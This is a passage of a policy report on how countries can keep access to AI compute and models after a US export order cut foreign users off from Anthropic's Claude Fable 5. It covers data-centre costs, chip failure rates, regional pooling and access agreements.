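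Nine days before the Fable order, the Commission also proposed a package of laws that includes a plan to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade, across chips, cloud, AI and software, though the Commission had not decided who would pay. Only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty. American companies could compete for the rest, so they could operate much of the new capacity in Europe, as they do in Britain.

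### Cassava's data centres in Africa

Africa's best-known project belongs to a private company, Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. In March 2025 it announced that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and then 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Even if it installs them all, the five countries will share 15,000 chips, less than half the number in India's subsidised pool.

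A nearby data centre would give a company like Qhala in Kenya faster connections and free it from working around American office hours. Customers could also keep sensitive data in the country. But Cassava has to recover its investment, so Qhala would have to pay prices high enough to cover it unless a government or donor subsidised them, as India does.

Cassava offers its customers an African operator, which the big American clouds can't, but it doesn't give them a choice of operators. If the company failed or got into a dispute with a Kenyan hospital, the hospital might have no nearby alternative. Cassava's investors include Google and an American government agency, the International Development Finance Corporation. Their minority stakes give Cassava a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, though they don't let the investors shut down a data centre. The US export controls of October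 2023 also require a licence to send chips to a few dozen countries, including Egypt, but chips for the other four countries don't need one.

### What keeps working after a cut-off

Owning the chips buys time. How much depends on what the supplier or foreign government withdraws:

| What stops | Effect in the first weeks | Effect after some years |
|---|---|---|
| A model that a foreign company hosts | The service ends | Users have moved to another model or gone without |
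| A foreign cloud company's staff and control software | The data centre may stop | Local engineers may rebuild the system |
| Subscription software | Some management and support tools may stop | The operator needs substitutes |
| Software updates | Existing versions still run | Security flaws accumulate, and new models may not run |
| New chips and spare parts | Almost none | The cluster shrinks and falls behind |

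The effect in the last row is slower than many people assume. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 148 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At that rate, about 6 per cent of a cluster's chips would develop a fault each year. Engineers can fix many faults by restarting the machine, but even if every fault destroyed a chip and no replacements came, nearly three quarters of the chips would still be working after five years. JUPITER could therefore lose its supply of Nvidia parts and remain a useful research machine for most of its planned life. Other components would also fail, particularly cooling pumps and network switches, but more countries make those.

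The effect of losing software support is harder to judge. Nvidia's basic drivers don't expire, but it sells a fuller software package by annual subscription. An operator that stopped getting updates could disconnect the cluster from the internet to protect it from attackers, which would suit a weapons laboratory but not a public cloud. It could also stockpile spare parts and copies of all the software it needs. Both are cheap compared with the chips, and a government that pays for a national cluster could require them in the contract.

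In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it that India had not joined. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The case shows that a local court can influence a supplier that has a business in the country to protect. An Indian court would have had less effect on the suspension of Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic could not have obeyed an order to restore access without breaking American law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the June order an escalation in the American use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

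An operator with no American parent company or staff is largely out of reach of such orders while it runs the machines it already has. By this standard, JUPITER is the safest of the three projects, followed by India's pool, at least for the chips that Indian companies own. Chips designed to require foreign renewals, like the guarantee processors described earlier, would put all three projects in the same position as Fable's users.

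### What 10,000 chips would cost Rwanda

Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, plans to spend $7.5 billion on a project in Delhi with 95,000 Nvidia chips, according to Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race*. If that covers the chips, the machines around them and the buildings, the project will cost about $79,000 per chip. Governments can sometimes pay less per chip. The JUPITER supercomputer's budget was €500 million, including several years of running costs, which is less than $25,000 per chip, though its chips are from an older and much slower generation.

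At Yotta's price, a cluster of 10,000 chips would cost $790 million. If each chip draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster would need 20 megawatts and use 175 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $17.5 million at 10 cents each. If the owner keeps the building but replaces the chips and servers after five years, for two thirds of the original price, the replacement would cost about $527 million.

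| Item | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| First cluster and building | $790 million |
| Electricity | $175 million |
| New chips and servers after five years | $530 million |
| **Total, without staff or repairs** | **about $1.5 billion** |

Rwanda, a low-income country whose government is keen on technology, spends about 0.7 per cent of its national income on research and development, according to an older figure. At the size of its 2024 economy, that is roughly $100 million a year, including spending by businesses and donors. The cluster would cost $150 million a year, 1.5 times the country's entire research and development spending, and would use about 5 per cent of its generating capacity.

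Sharing or renting the chips would change the cost considerably. A cluster of about 150 chips, roughly the number the UN's proposed fund might buy for each country, would cost $12 million at the same price, or between 2 and 3 per cent of Rwanda's research spending over five years. Such a cluster would be enough to adapt existing models to Kinyarwanda, the national language, and to keep a few important public services running if a foreign supplier left.

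The replacement cost depends on how much computing power the country wants in five years' time. If the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year, the estimate Gomes uses, Rwanda could replace the original capacity for about $90 million. The $530 million in the table would buy a much faster cluster, which it would need only to keep up with everybody else.

### How much independence to aim for

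Full independence would require a country to make its own chips and the machines that make them. China is trying, with a far bigger industry than most countries could build, but it still relies partly on smuggled chips. After the Fable order, Indians discussed a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about $5 billion. The fund might produce good Indian models, but it could not replace Taiwan's chip factories.

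Most governments have a more modest aim. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggests that "AI agency" describes this aim better than sovereignty. A country has agency if it can make choices that serve its own interests. It can keep using foreign models and chips if it has several suppliers and a domestic fallback. The memo draws on a workshop held five days after the Fable order.

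Buying from several suppliers costs much less than building computing power, but it gives little protection against a foreign government if all the suppliers are from that government's country, as with India's five chipmakers. The alternative to American technology is usually Chinese technology, which exposes the buyer to pressure from Beijing and may antagonize Washington. Open-weight models avoid some of this problem because the buyer can run them without the developer. A hospital could use the best American model every day and keep a downloaded one ready, testing once a month that its systems still work after the switch. Many services that had to switch would lose some quality for a few weeks. Governments should spend first on the services that could not manage with the weaker model.

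According to the memo, a country might also use leverage to discourage others from cutting it off if it supplies minerals or cheap electricity, or is a large market. But it may be able to use such a threat only once, because companies then look for other suppliers. India and Brazil have enough leverage to try this, but Rwanda probably doesn't.

### Pooling among middle powers

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed after the order that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance describes a broader version, a "third stack" that a group of countries would build from open models and varied hardware as an alternative to American and Chinese technology. If these countries bought hardware together, they could demand better terms from Nvidia than any of them could get alone.

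A pool also makes better use of expensive machines. Ten countries that each need 10,000 chips for a month or two a year could share one cluster. EuroHPC shows that sharing can work among governments that already have common courts and a common budget. It would be harder for countries without these, because they would have to agree on where to put the chips and whose jobs go first.

The most sensitive question would be how much power the host country has over the building. Members could reduce that power by spreading the pool over three or four sites and agreeing that if one host cut the others off, those members would get its share of the remaining sites. Each member should also keep copies of its data and models at home. Even then, the pool would still depend on American permission in some places. Singapore has needed US licences for advanced chips since November 2026, so a site there could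 not expand without US approval, whereas one in Canada could.

According to the memo, the United States could see a third stack as a threat to its security and might try to break up the pool by offering members separate deals. Such an offer would tempt a government that could get 100,000 chips next year by leaving but might wait five years for its share of a common project. The Emirates' licence-free access shows how good a separate deal can be.

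### Assured access in return for safety commitments

An American promise of continued access would be cheaper for most countries than building any computing power. In the memo's version, the United States would offer reliable access to its most capable models, and the other country would accept commitments on safety and security. It might agree to protect its data centres against theft, investigate misuse and report serious incidents. The United States would also gain, because it would keep a customer and have fewer places to worry about.

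The promise has to come from the US government, because a company's contract can't override an order from its own government. Even if Anthropic had offered every customer 90 days' notice, it would still have had to switch Fable off on 12 June. As the memo says, many governments do not currently see the United States as a reliable long-term partner, and the quick refusal of Britain's request for an exemption has probably added to their doubts.

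The developer could deposit a copy of an older model, perhaps one generation behind, in a guarded data centre in the customer's country, which would be more convincing than a promise of continued service. The customer could start using the copy if the American service stopped. The copy could be stolen, so the country would have to commit to good security, which the United States wants anyway. The copy would become less useful as newer models appeared, so the agreement would have to require a replacement every year.

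Countries with nothing to offer would find it hard to get such terms. According to the memo, the bargain is most practical with states that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. The memo also reports that philanthropic organisations have begun to arrange for American AI companies to give poorer countries access for particular uses. That may help a health service in Rwanda, but it means a donor can also end the arrangement.

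### Protectionism, waste and shared dangers

Local technology companies gain when a government decides that foreign technology is dangerous. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who founded an initiative to promote European suppliers, called the EU package "very feeble". Nolan reports that she argued the Commission had given in to pressure from Washington and weakened an earlier mechanism for buying European. A stricter rule might reduce dependence further, but it could also make a hospital pay more for a worse service, and the hospital could not easily tell whether the extra money bought security or only added to a European supplier's profit. A government can limit this risk by naming the services that must survive a foreign cut-off and applying the strict rule only to those. The proposed 10 per cent is defensible if it covers the contracts for those services.

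Waste is a more immediate danger, because chips lose value whether or not anybody uses them. The 10,000-chip cluster in the Rwandan example would cost about $2 per chip-hour over its first five years if it ran constantly, and $20 if it were in use a tenth of the time. Sahdev makes a related criticism of India's programme, which spends more than 40 per cent of its budget on computing. He would rather spend the money on collecting good data in India's many languages, because few foreign companies will do that, whereas computing gets cheaper every year without Indian subsidies. His argument is strong for ordinary research but weaker for emergencies, when a country may be unable to buy computing at any price. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models. These would need fewer chips, so an interruption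 in supply would matter less.

The effect on shared dangers is harder to measure. More national clusters would give inspectors more sites to watch, and a government that had paid for its own models in order to escape American control might not welcome an international limit on them. According to the memo, debates about sovereignty rarely deal with catastrophic risks from AI. Even the Fable order, which the United States justified on security grounds, mostly made other governments worry about American power. If a future model is dangerous, some of these governments may assume that an American warning about it is another attempt to control them.

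Assured access also conflicts with the power to recall a dangerous model. A copy in a guarded data centre in Nairobi would protect Kenya against an unfair order, but it would also keep running if the United States had good reason to withdraw the model everywhere. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. An access agreement could allow recalls on condition that they applied to American users too. The June order, as written, did not meet that condition because it named only foreigners. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A model like Mythos, which the developer gives to a few defenders of important software, would need different terms. The United States can prosecute an American company that misuses it and may reasonably trust that company more than a foreign one, so foreign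 hospitals and power companies would have to become partners before an emergency began.
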